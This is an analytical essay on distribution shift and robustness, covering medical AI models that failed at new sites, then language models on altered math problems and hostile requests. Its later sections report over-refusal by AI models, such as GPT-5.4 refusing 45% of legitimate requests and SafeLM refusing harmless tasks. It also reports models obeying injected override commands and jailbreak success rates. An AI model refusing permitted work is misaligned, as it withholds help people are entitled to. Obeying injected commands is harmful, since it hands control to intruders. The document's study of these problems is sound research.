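A positive relation over a whole test set can also hide a negative one within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and searched the shifted test images for subsets on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse. In one dataset of wildlife photographs, the correlation between standard and shifted accuracy was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. Images in this subset were more often infrared or showed partly hidden animals, while the others tended to show animals in daylight at the centre of the frame, as in the training data.

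These subsets made up 6% of the shifted images in a dataset of sketches and over 70% in one of chest X-rays.

A search for images that produce a negative correlation is bound to find some, so the sizes overstate how common the problem is. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against coincidence by choosing the images with one group of models and measuring the correlation with another. Random subsets had strongly positive correlations. The images that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so the selected images aren't just difficult ones. But the models in both groups had similar designs and the same training data, and a negative correlation doesn't show which feature caused the errors.

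*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and attributes the line itself to the choice of benchmarks, most of which lack the shifts that would make relying on a shortcut lower a model's accuracy. If so, we could infer less from the line about other conditions. The result would still hold for the rebuilt test sets, because their makers were trying to reproduce the original conditions and had no reason to avoid shifts that would hurt the models.

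The overall correlation for the chest X-rays was 0.86, so the more accurate models were usually the better choice for the new hospital's patients as a whole. But they were worse for patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and a hospital that chose a model by looking only at the average would not have noticed.

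## Deployed models that failed at new sites, on new populations and over time

A model may be less accurate at a new hospital than its developer reported. One possible cause is that the model relies on a shortcut feature, such as a mark that one hospital's X-ray equipment leaves on every image. But the new patients may also be harder to diagnose, the equipment or records may differ, or the hospital may define the disease differently. The developer's test may also have been too easy, so that the model was never as accurate as reported. Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) explains only the losses that come from fitting a model closely to its original conditions. It doesn't explain losses due to harder patients, who would lower the accuracy of any model, simple or complex.

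Most studies of medical models report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't depend directly on how common the disease is, but it does depend on who the patients without the disease are. For example, a patient with pneumonia is easier to tell apart from a healthy person than from someone with heart failure.

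### Pneumonia and the hospital in the image

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained the same type of network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together. They tested each network on new patients from those hospitals and on patients from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The table gives the AUCs.

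| Training images | NIH patients | Mount Sinai patients | Both together | Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on NIH patients, a drop of 0.085. The network trained at NIH scored 0.055 lower on Mount Sinai patients than on NIH patients. Both networks also scored lower on Indiana patients than on patients from the site where they were trained, but those differences could be due to chance, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

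The AUC of 0.931 for the network trained at both hospitals exaggerates both its advantage over the other networks and its drop in Indiana. On patients from either hospital alone, it was about as good as the network trained only there. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so recognizing the hospital helped a great deal. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the images with pneumonia but only 20% of those without it. Ranking patients only by hospital gives an AUC of 0.861.

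All the Indiana images come from the same hospital system, so identifying the system doesn't help a network predict pneumonia there. The combined network still had the highest AUC of the three networks in Indiana. Most of its apparent loss therefore came from an inflated original score, and training on both hospitals probably didn't make it worse at finding pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues confirmed that a network can recognize which hospital an image came from. The network they trained to do this was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient helped to identify the hospital, but most regions of an image were enough on their own, possibly because the hospitals process or compress their images differently.

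To test whether the networks use such clues, the team drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
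| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Networks that did better at the training hospitals did worse in Indiana. This result passes the test for cause, although the networks' exact order is uncertain because there were few Indiana cases. The fragility also depends on the data, since the same training method led to almost no loss when both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate. Balancing the rates lowers the score at the training hospitals, but the lost points came from recognizing the hospital and had no diagnostic value.

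Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the type of scanner helped predict the diagnosis. A model that relied on scanner type could lose accuracy when the hospital replaced its scanners.

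Besides shortcuts, differences in patients and labels may also explain some of the losses between hospitals. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. The Mount Sinai labels also used a broader definition of pneumonia than those elsewhere, because software counted a case whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues could not determine how much each difference contributed.

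### A sepsis score and the definition of sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The first version was a penalized logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of facts about the patient. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

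Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019, and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, but only 12% of those stays involved sepsis. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

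In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the discrepancy. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official American ones and excluded scores recorded after clinicians had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't useful to hospitals or patients. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

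The model may also have used a shortcut. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect sepsis. A model can use such a clue to predict a billing code well without warning anyone earlier. Because this case combines a possible shortcut with an unsuitable outcome and an overly optimistic test, the drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost by moving to a new hospital.

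The definition of sepsis alone can change a model's measured accuracy. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model silently during 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. They scored the same predictions against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used in American hospital quality reports, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which researchers commonly use, and 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance.

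Epic released this second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. The table compares the health systems at thresholds that catch 60% of sepsis cases.

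| Health system | AUC | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 39% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 44% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 72% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 60% | 35 | 20% |

Independent testing this time found no general drop from the AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. Results and thresholds still varied considerably between systems. At Michigan, a threshold of 35 would have caught far fewer than 60% of cases.

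Part of the variation probably comes from the mix of patients. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. A model can fairly easily give them low scores, which raises the overall AUC. The AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. MetroHealth's median visit lasted about five hours and Michigan's about 22, so MetroHealth probably had many more of these easy cases. A model could therefore have a lower AUC at one hospital than at another without being any worse at judging similar patients.

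The newer figures are also somewhat optimistic. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

### Patients missing from the training data

Skin-cancer models learn mostly from pictures of light skin. To find out how they do on other patients, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics. A biopsy had established whether each lesion was malignant. They matched the patients with dark skin to patients with light skin by diagnosis, age and sex as far as possible, then tested three published models.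 These are the AUCs:

| Model | Developers' test | All Stanford images | Light skin | Dark skin | Common diseases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

All three models did worse on dark skin, where DeepDerm was no better than guessing. At its original alert threshold, DeepDerm caught 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin. But skin tone can't explain most of the overall drop, because even on light skin the AUCs were 0.20 to 0.30 below those in the developers' tests. Uncommon diseases explain some of the drop, since leaving them out recovered about a sixth to a third of the loss, depending on the model.

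Another possible cause is that the Stanford images show only lesions that a doctor thought worth a biopsy, so the harmless ones are unusually hard to tell from cancer. Equipment also matters, because HAM 10000 was trained only on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a special magnifier, while the Stanford images were ordinary close-up photographs. Differences between clinics are a less likely cause for DeepDerm, because its training data included images from the same sites, as *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021) points out.

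Three dermatologists who judged the photographs also did worse on dark skin, catching 59% of cancers compared with 72% on light skin. The photographs of dark skin may be harder to judge, or dermatologists may have less practice with them. Either way, a model trained on labels that dermatologists assign by eye will learn from more mistakes on dark skin.

Retraining on the Stanford images closed the gap. AUC rose for both groups, to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin for DeepDerm, and to 0.74 and 0.77 for HAM 10000. Training methods designed to make a model fairer had not reduced DeepDerm's gap without the new images, which suggests that the main problem was missing data. However, the retrained models were tested only on images from the same Stanford collection.

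Later work gives more weight to the mix of diseases. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google model on 2,500 new cases from 22 clinics. The model's top three guesses included the correct diagnosis for 74% of the cases that clinicians had photographed and 71% of those that patients had photographed. When the team resampled the cases to match the mix of conditions in the training data, these figures rose to 84% and 79%. Errors were associated with certain types of condition but not with age, sex or skin tone. The evidence on skin tone is weak, though, because only 63 cases were recorded as having one of the two darkest skin types.

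Retraining only the model's last layer, with extra examples of rarer conditions, raised accuracy to 86% and 84%, about the same accuracy as retraining the whole network achieved. The network had already learned most of the features it needed, as with the birds on misleading backgrounds.

That isn't always so. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, compared a network specialized in skin cancer with three networks trained more broadly. They kept each network's features fixed and trained a new last layer for each task. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of each class's accuracy.

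| Network | Skin-cancer images | Mostly other skin conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer specialist | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| DermLIP (skin images with text) | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| MONET (skin images with text) | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| DINOv3 (general photographs) | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The specialist network scored highest on the kind of images it was trained for and lowest on the others, where guessing would score about 0.14. HOT predicts this reversal, and of the medical cases, this one most closely resembles the optimized forest. The specialist's features grouped cancer images well but hardly grouped the other conditions, so a new last layer had little information for telling those conditions apart. With ten labelled images per category, DermLIP reached 0.41, while the specialist stayed at 0.19.

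The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialization, as Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge, because the specialist model also had a different design and much less pretraining. The broader networks may have held up better because they were trained on more kinds of image, as CLIP was. The cancer images were also largely dermoscopic, so the equipment probably changed along with the disease.

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that the mix of diseases matters more than skin tone, for which they found gaps of 0.10 to 0.18. Those gaps are imprecise because each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images. Chance alone would also produce a gap, since each one is the difference between the best and worst of three groups and can never be negative. Daneshjou and colleagues compared matched patients, which gives better evidence that skin tone has an effect of its own.

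### Flu searches, a pandemic and ageing models

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. It was meant to predict the official figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which takes longer to appear. In February 2013, news broke that the estimates were more than double the official figure (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014, *The Parable of Google Flu*). Lazer put the error at 130% at the winter peak and noted that the estimates had been far too high for three years.

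Lazer and colleagues name two main causes. One is what they call "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge dataset can replace traditional data collection. Google had picked, from 50 million search terms, those that best matched only 1,152 data points, so some were bound to match by chance. Its developers had to remove shortcut features such as terms about high-school basketball, which is in season in winter, as flu is. The other cause is that Google kept changing its search engine, which changed what people searched for, just as replacing a hospital's scanners changes the images a model receives.

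The target was the CDC's figure throughout, so a change of target can't explain the gap. That figure is an imperfect measure of flu, because flu-like illness doesn't necessarily track infections with the influenza virus, as Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) note in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*. Google had updated the model in September 2009 with data from the start of the swine flu pandemic, according to Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, so the model wasn't simply out of date. Regular correction would have helped more than a single update. Lazer and colleagues argue that the system "could have largely healed itself" by using the official reports as they came in.

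COVID-19 changed conditions in hospitals much faster. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

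The study didn't measure whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts may have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to them for bacterial sepsis.

In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which included patients from almost a year later. The later patients may have been different, or the first set may by chance have included patients who were easier to classify.

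To measure ageing more systematically, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, used 32 datasets: 15 on flight delays, 11 on share prices, four on waiting times in hospital clinics and two on the weather. None had abrupt changes. For each dataset, they trained four types of model on a year of data ending at a random date *t*₀ and tested them some time later. Each combination of model and dataset went through 20,000 such trials. Their measure of ageing after a delay of *dT* days is

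$$E_{\text{rel}}(dT)=\frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+dT)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled since training.

Performance deteriorated in 91% of the 128 combinations. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a year or more and then failed suddenly. In some cases the typical error stayed low but the worst errors grew, which a hospital or airline could miss if it monitored only the average. The paper gives no threshold for what counts as deterioration, so the 91% figure indicates how common deterioration was but not how severe. Most of the 32 datasets came from two fields, so they don't amount to 32 independent pieces of evidence.

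Vela and colleagues found that different models aged differently on the same dataset, which shows that some models degrade much less than others under the same change in the data. They conclude that the causes of ageing lie in the models and not in the data. This conclusion is too strong, because a model can only age if something about the data changes, even if the change is too subtle to see on a graph.

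More reassuringly, Dutta and colleagues found no decline in the weekly AUC of Epic's second sepsis model from mid-March to the end of August 2024. The hospitals had trained the model on data from the first five months of 2023, so its newest training data were already more than nine months old when monitoring began. Less than six months of monitoring can't rule out a slower decline or a sudden failure later.

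### Did simpler models lose less?

If close fitting makes models fragile, a simpler model should lose less accuracy when conditions change and may even overtake a more complex one. Vela and colleagues report results on one weather dataset that fit this prediction. A neural network was accurate for about a year and then broke down, while ridge regression, a simple linear method, stayed accurate on the same training and test data.

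However, their measure favours models that start out worse. Suppose a neural network's error rises from 1 to 2 and a linear model's rises from 3 to 4. The network's relative error is 2 and the linear model's is 1.33, although the network's error is still half the linear model's. A breakdown as severe as the one on the weather data could well leave the linear model more accurate, but the relative errors don't show how often that happened across the 32 datasets.

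According to Lazer and colleagues, a simple projection from official reports that were already three weeks old gave better estimates than Google Flu Trends. This is a serious failure for a system meant to be faster than the official reports. But the projection also used better information, since the reports measured doctor visits directly. Combining the reports with the search data worked better than using either alone, so the search data were still useful.

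By contrast, in the 2026 comparison of two sepsis models by Wong and colleagues, the more complex model was better at every site and every threshold. The first version, a weighted sum, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, while the second version, which uses trees, had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Wong and colleagues also rate the second version above hand-made scores such as SOFA, which adds up points for signs of organ failure, but they base that judgment on results from other studies.

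This comparison isn't a fair test of complexity either. Each health system had retrained the second version on its own patients but used the first as Epic supplied it. The second version was also trained to predict Sepsis-3, the definition the study used to score both. Staff saw only the second version's alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that count toward a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. Wong and colleagues think this probably had little effect, because the rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch. A test of the second version's robustness would need to measure how well it does without retraining, and the study has no data on that.

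Simplicity does not protect a model that relies on a shortcut, and what a model relies on seems to matter more than how complex it is. Ranking chest X-rays by hospital is about as simple as a model can be. Its AUC is 0.861 on the mixture of NIH and Mount Sinai images but exactly 0.5 at any single hospital, a larger drop than any of the networks had. Epic's first sepsis model was also simple, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

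### How large the losses usually are

Google Flu Trends and Epic's first sepsis model are well known because they failed, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a systematic review, combined the results of many studies and found that the AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. All three models tested on the Stanford images had a larger gap. The review also found that performance was highest in specialist clinics and lowest with smartphone pictures.

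Accuracy can drop much more when a test deliberately includes harder cases. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best entry in a 2019 skin-imaging competition fell from a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a dataset meant to reflect the variety of real clinics. Diagnoses missing from the training data were particularly difficult.

The two pneumonia networks trained at a single hospital lost between 0.025 and 0.085 of AUC at other sites. Zech and colleagues note that a model can even do better at a new site, for example if doctors there have labelled the images more carefully. Epic's second sepsis model was tested in five health systems, all of which had retrained it on their own patients. Its AUC matched or exceeded the lowest value Epic had reported in four of them and was 0.01 below that value in the fifth. In August 2025, more than 100 health care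 organizations were still using the first version, which has the same weights at every site.

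## Language models on altered questions and hostile requests

Tests of language models can change one thing at a time, because anyone can rewrite a question and check whether the answer is still right. When a medical model moves to a new hospital, several things usually change at once. The best-known test of this kind for language models builds on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its 1,319 test problems are public, so a model may have been trained on them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers to find out how much scores depend on the particular problems.

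### Changed names, numbers and details

Each template limits the values allowed, for example so that a division gives a whole number. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of every problem, making 50 test sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models on them. Of these models, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical altered set. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by almost nothing, while that of several small models fell more.

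The models may have memorized some of the original problems. But all 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easy, every model would score higher on them. The results from the 21 models are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also treat the spread in a model's scores across altered sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. The best and worst of the 50 sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance can explain gaps that large. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of four points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores are typically about 18 points apart.

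Another experiment added whole clauses to the problems. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Adding a further discount after 25 minutes lowers the price to $24, and adding a 25% discount on large bills lowers it to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause. These clauses change the answer, although *LPDS* (2026), which reuses the templates, describes them as irrelevant. The experiment therefore shows that models do worse on harder problems, which provides little evidence about robustness.

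The most striking result came from adding truly irrelevant details to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell by more than 65% for the worst-affected model, and it also fell a lot for o1-preview, then one of the strongest. Most models did no better when shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra detail.

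Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained only problems in which every detail mattered. If so, the models learned to use every number as a shortcut, much as an image classifier can rely on the water behind a duck, and they fail selectively, as highly optimized tolerance (HOT) predicts. Mirzadeh and colleagues also report that newer models lost more accuracy than older ones on these problems, which would pass the test for cause.

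### How newer models do

Later results point the other way. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of problems from AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. They made changes such as inserting double negations, reversing the order of the sentences or interleaving two problems, and told the model how to undo them. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average loss among five models with public weights was as high as 54%, but any answer unfinished after 32,000 tokens (word fragments) counted as wrong, so the token limit may explain some of that loss.

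The exception among the leading models was Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus, which lost 52%, largely because it refused many of the altered prompts. Its safety training may have made it more likely to refuse garbled text. If so, the loss reflects that training rather than its mathematical ability.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 altered versions of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, graded by how much the text changed. The study tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 mini, all older than GPT-5.4. A model "collapses" at the first level of change where its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and odd formatting well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant sentences that made GPT-4o mini collapse, although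 these sentences may have been less misleading than the detail about the small kiwis.

All four models failed on two kinds of alteration. When extra instructions contradicted the problem, every model's performance collapsed at one or more levels. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, the models usually calculated an answer instead of pointing out that there wasn't one. They were much better at noticing missing information.

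When wording changes, the more accurate models are generally less fragile, as they were on the rebuilt image test sets, and the test for cause fails. The size of the improvement since 2024 is uncertain because none of these studies gave the same test to the leading models of both years. The gap also hasn't closed everywhere. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that renamed variables, distracting details and similar changes can still lower frontier models' accuracy on olympiad problems, but it gives only selected examples, so we can't tell from it how common such failures are.

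### Refusing too little and too much

Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests. In simplified form, this safety training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ordinary}}}\big[L_{\text{help}}(\theta,x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{misuse}}}\big[L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta,x)\big],$$

where the first loss is high if the model fails to help with an ordinary request and the second is high if it helps with a harmful one. The weight λ sets the balance, much as β does in TRADES. *D*_misuse contains the misuse that the developers expected, so it plays the part of the planner's forecast of sparks.

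*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) cites work by Wei and colleagues, which identifies two weaknesses in safety training. It can conflict with helpfulness, a trade-off like the possible one between accuracy and robustness, and it can fail to carry over to new situations. The paper also cites evidence that open models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse, so a model could recognize a harmful request and still answer it. Similarly, the bird classifiers had learned to recognize birds but relied on the background.

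How high the price is depends on how well a model can tell the two kinds of request apart. Suppose it gives each request a suspicion score, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and refuses everything above a threshold:

| Distance between average scores of harmless and harmful requests | Threshold above the harmless average | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
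|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | 2 | 2% | 2% |

Lowering the threshold buys safety at the expense of usefulness. Better discrimination improves both.

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) found both patterns when it tested AI agents on fraudulent requests and on legitimate ones that the agent could verify. Fraud rarely succeeded against GPT-5.4, but the model also refused 45% of the legitimate requests. Three other models carried out every legitimate request but verified at most 12.5% of them first, and these models were easy to defraud.

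The paper's own agent, whose scenarios changed during training, completed 87.5% of legitimate requests and refused 5%. It usually checked first, which gave it information that the message didn't contain. Fraud still succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a version trained without the changing scenarios. The rates suggest there were only about 40 test tasks, so they are rough. Still, GPT-5.4 evidently refused more often than robustness required.

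*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate requests from people who defend computer networks. In 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned defence competition, models refused 12.2% of these requests. The rate was 19.5% for a safety-focused model, 10.2% for a frontier model and 6.6% for an open model. Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of comparable requests without them.

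The paper concludes that models go by keywords, which would be another shortcut, but most of the unnecessary refusals must have some other cause. The three rates together imply that only about one request in 20 contained such words, and that those requests account for roughly an eighth of the refusals.

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake, which makes them overcautious without making them any safer. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives hand-picked examples from SafeLM, a safety-trained model. The model declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, and it declined to design an advertisement for diapers because the request involved children's products.

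Measuring only resistance to attack doesn't show whether a model also refuses harmless requests. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers chose among trained versions of Google's Gemma and Gemini models by the harmonic mean of two scores, one for resisting harmful requests and one for answering harmless requests that look harmful. The harmonic mean of scores *a* and *b*, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), is high only when both scores are high. A model that refuses everything gets zero, one with scores of 90% and 50% gets 64%, and one with 75% on both gets 75%.

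A little evidence also supports conservation. In *Strong but Brittle* (2025), models that refused more harmless requests were also more vulnerable to one type of attack, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation is based on only nine data points from three models. It also compares different models rather than one model before and after safety training, so it can't show that gaining one kind of robustness caused the loss of another.

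### Larger models and longer reasoning

The leading models are generally larger than older ones and write out more reasoning before they answer. Either difference could explain why they handle altered questions better. Golikov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus only at very high reasoning settings, so their main comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of reasoning.

A second experiment in the same paper is more informative about model size. Golikov and colleagues asked each model to solve several unrelated, unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. As the number of earlier problems grew, accuracy on the last one fell in all the open models they tested, which ranged from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The proprietary models maintained their accuracy better, but to limit costs, the researchers tested them on at most one sequence length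 beyond the baseline.

They suggest that a model's earlier reasoning stays in its context and draws attention away from the current problem. They traced how some of the open models divided their attention between the old problems and the new one, and found support for this explanation. If so, longer reasoning can itself disrupt a model's performance, even when each question is clear. They propose clearing the context between steps or handing steps to separate agents. This would address the cause directly, whereas a seventeenfold difference in model size did not remove the problem.

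Letting a model write and run a program doesn't necessarily help either. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of answering GSM-Symbolic problems and found that one code-based method was the least robust. Models already did school arithmetic reliably in written reasoning, so there were few arithmetic errors for a program to prevent. If the model misread the problem, the program carried out the wrong calculation, whereas a model reasoning in writing sometimes recovered from the mistake.

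Extra reasoning can fail to help at all with hostile requests. In Strong but Brittle, two types of attack on gpt-oss, an open model family from OpenAI, succeeded more than 85% of the time at every level of reasoning effort from low to high. The reasoning model in Golsefid's comparison, o4-mini, likewise failed on contradictory instructions and impossible premises. These are too few models to generalize from, but my best reading is that extra reasoning helps a model carry out a task correctly and didn't help here because the models had accepted the wrong task.

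### What counts as the right answer

Tests of robust accuracy for images keep the label fixed and limit how much each pixel can change. Neither convention carries over easily to text. If the problem said that Oliver ate five of his kiwis, rather than that five were small, only a few words would differ, but the correct answer would be 185. Golsefid measures most changes by the share of characters altered, which doesn't show whether the meaning has changed. Another language model has to check that, so the measured robustness depends partly on that model.

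Contradictory instructions are even harder to judge. The study counts a model as wrong if it obeys an added command to ignore the problem. That is reasonable if the command comes from an intruder, but a user is entitled to change the question. The right response depends on who wrote the command, which may not be clear from the text.

Refusals cause a similar difficulty. When Claude declined to answer a garbled mathematics problem, its refusal was scored as an error on the benchmark, though the same caution might have counted as a success on a safety test.

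It can be unclear whether an answer is harmful, even when everyone agrees that the request is. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) generated 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests, without any special attack. For every request, at least one answer contained no typical refusal phrases, so a method that looks for those phrases gave a "success rate" of 100%. Reading the answers by hand gave about 42%. The paper calls this figure informal because it rests on one person's judgment.

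The same experiment shows why the number of attempts matters. An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer to the same image every time, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With *p* = 1%, a model responds safely to 99% of single attempts but has a 63% chance of giving at least one unsafe response in 100 independent attempts.

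### What varied training selects

Training on varied images made classifiers more robust, and varied data probably explains much of CLIP's robustness. This suggests that more varied training could help language models too. Many of them now go through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Varying the tasks can then reinforce behaviour that scores well on all of them but isn't what the developers wanted.

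*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for how a behaviour spreads. If it occurs in a share π of attempts, and those attempts score better than the alternatives by an average (normalized) advantage *Ā*, each batch of training raises its log-weight by

$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\cdot\pi\cdot\bar{A},$$

where κη is a constant of the training method. The report compares predictions based on prevalence and advantage with what happened in 318 training runs. Prevalence before reinforcement learning was informative, but some behaviours became far more or less common during it.

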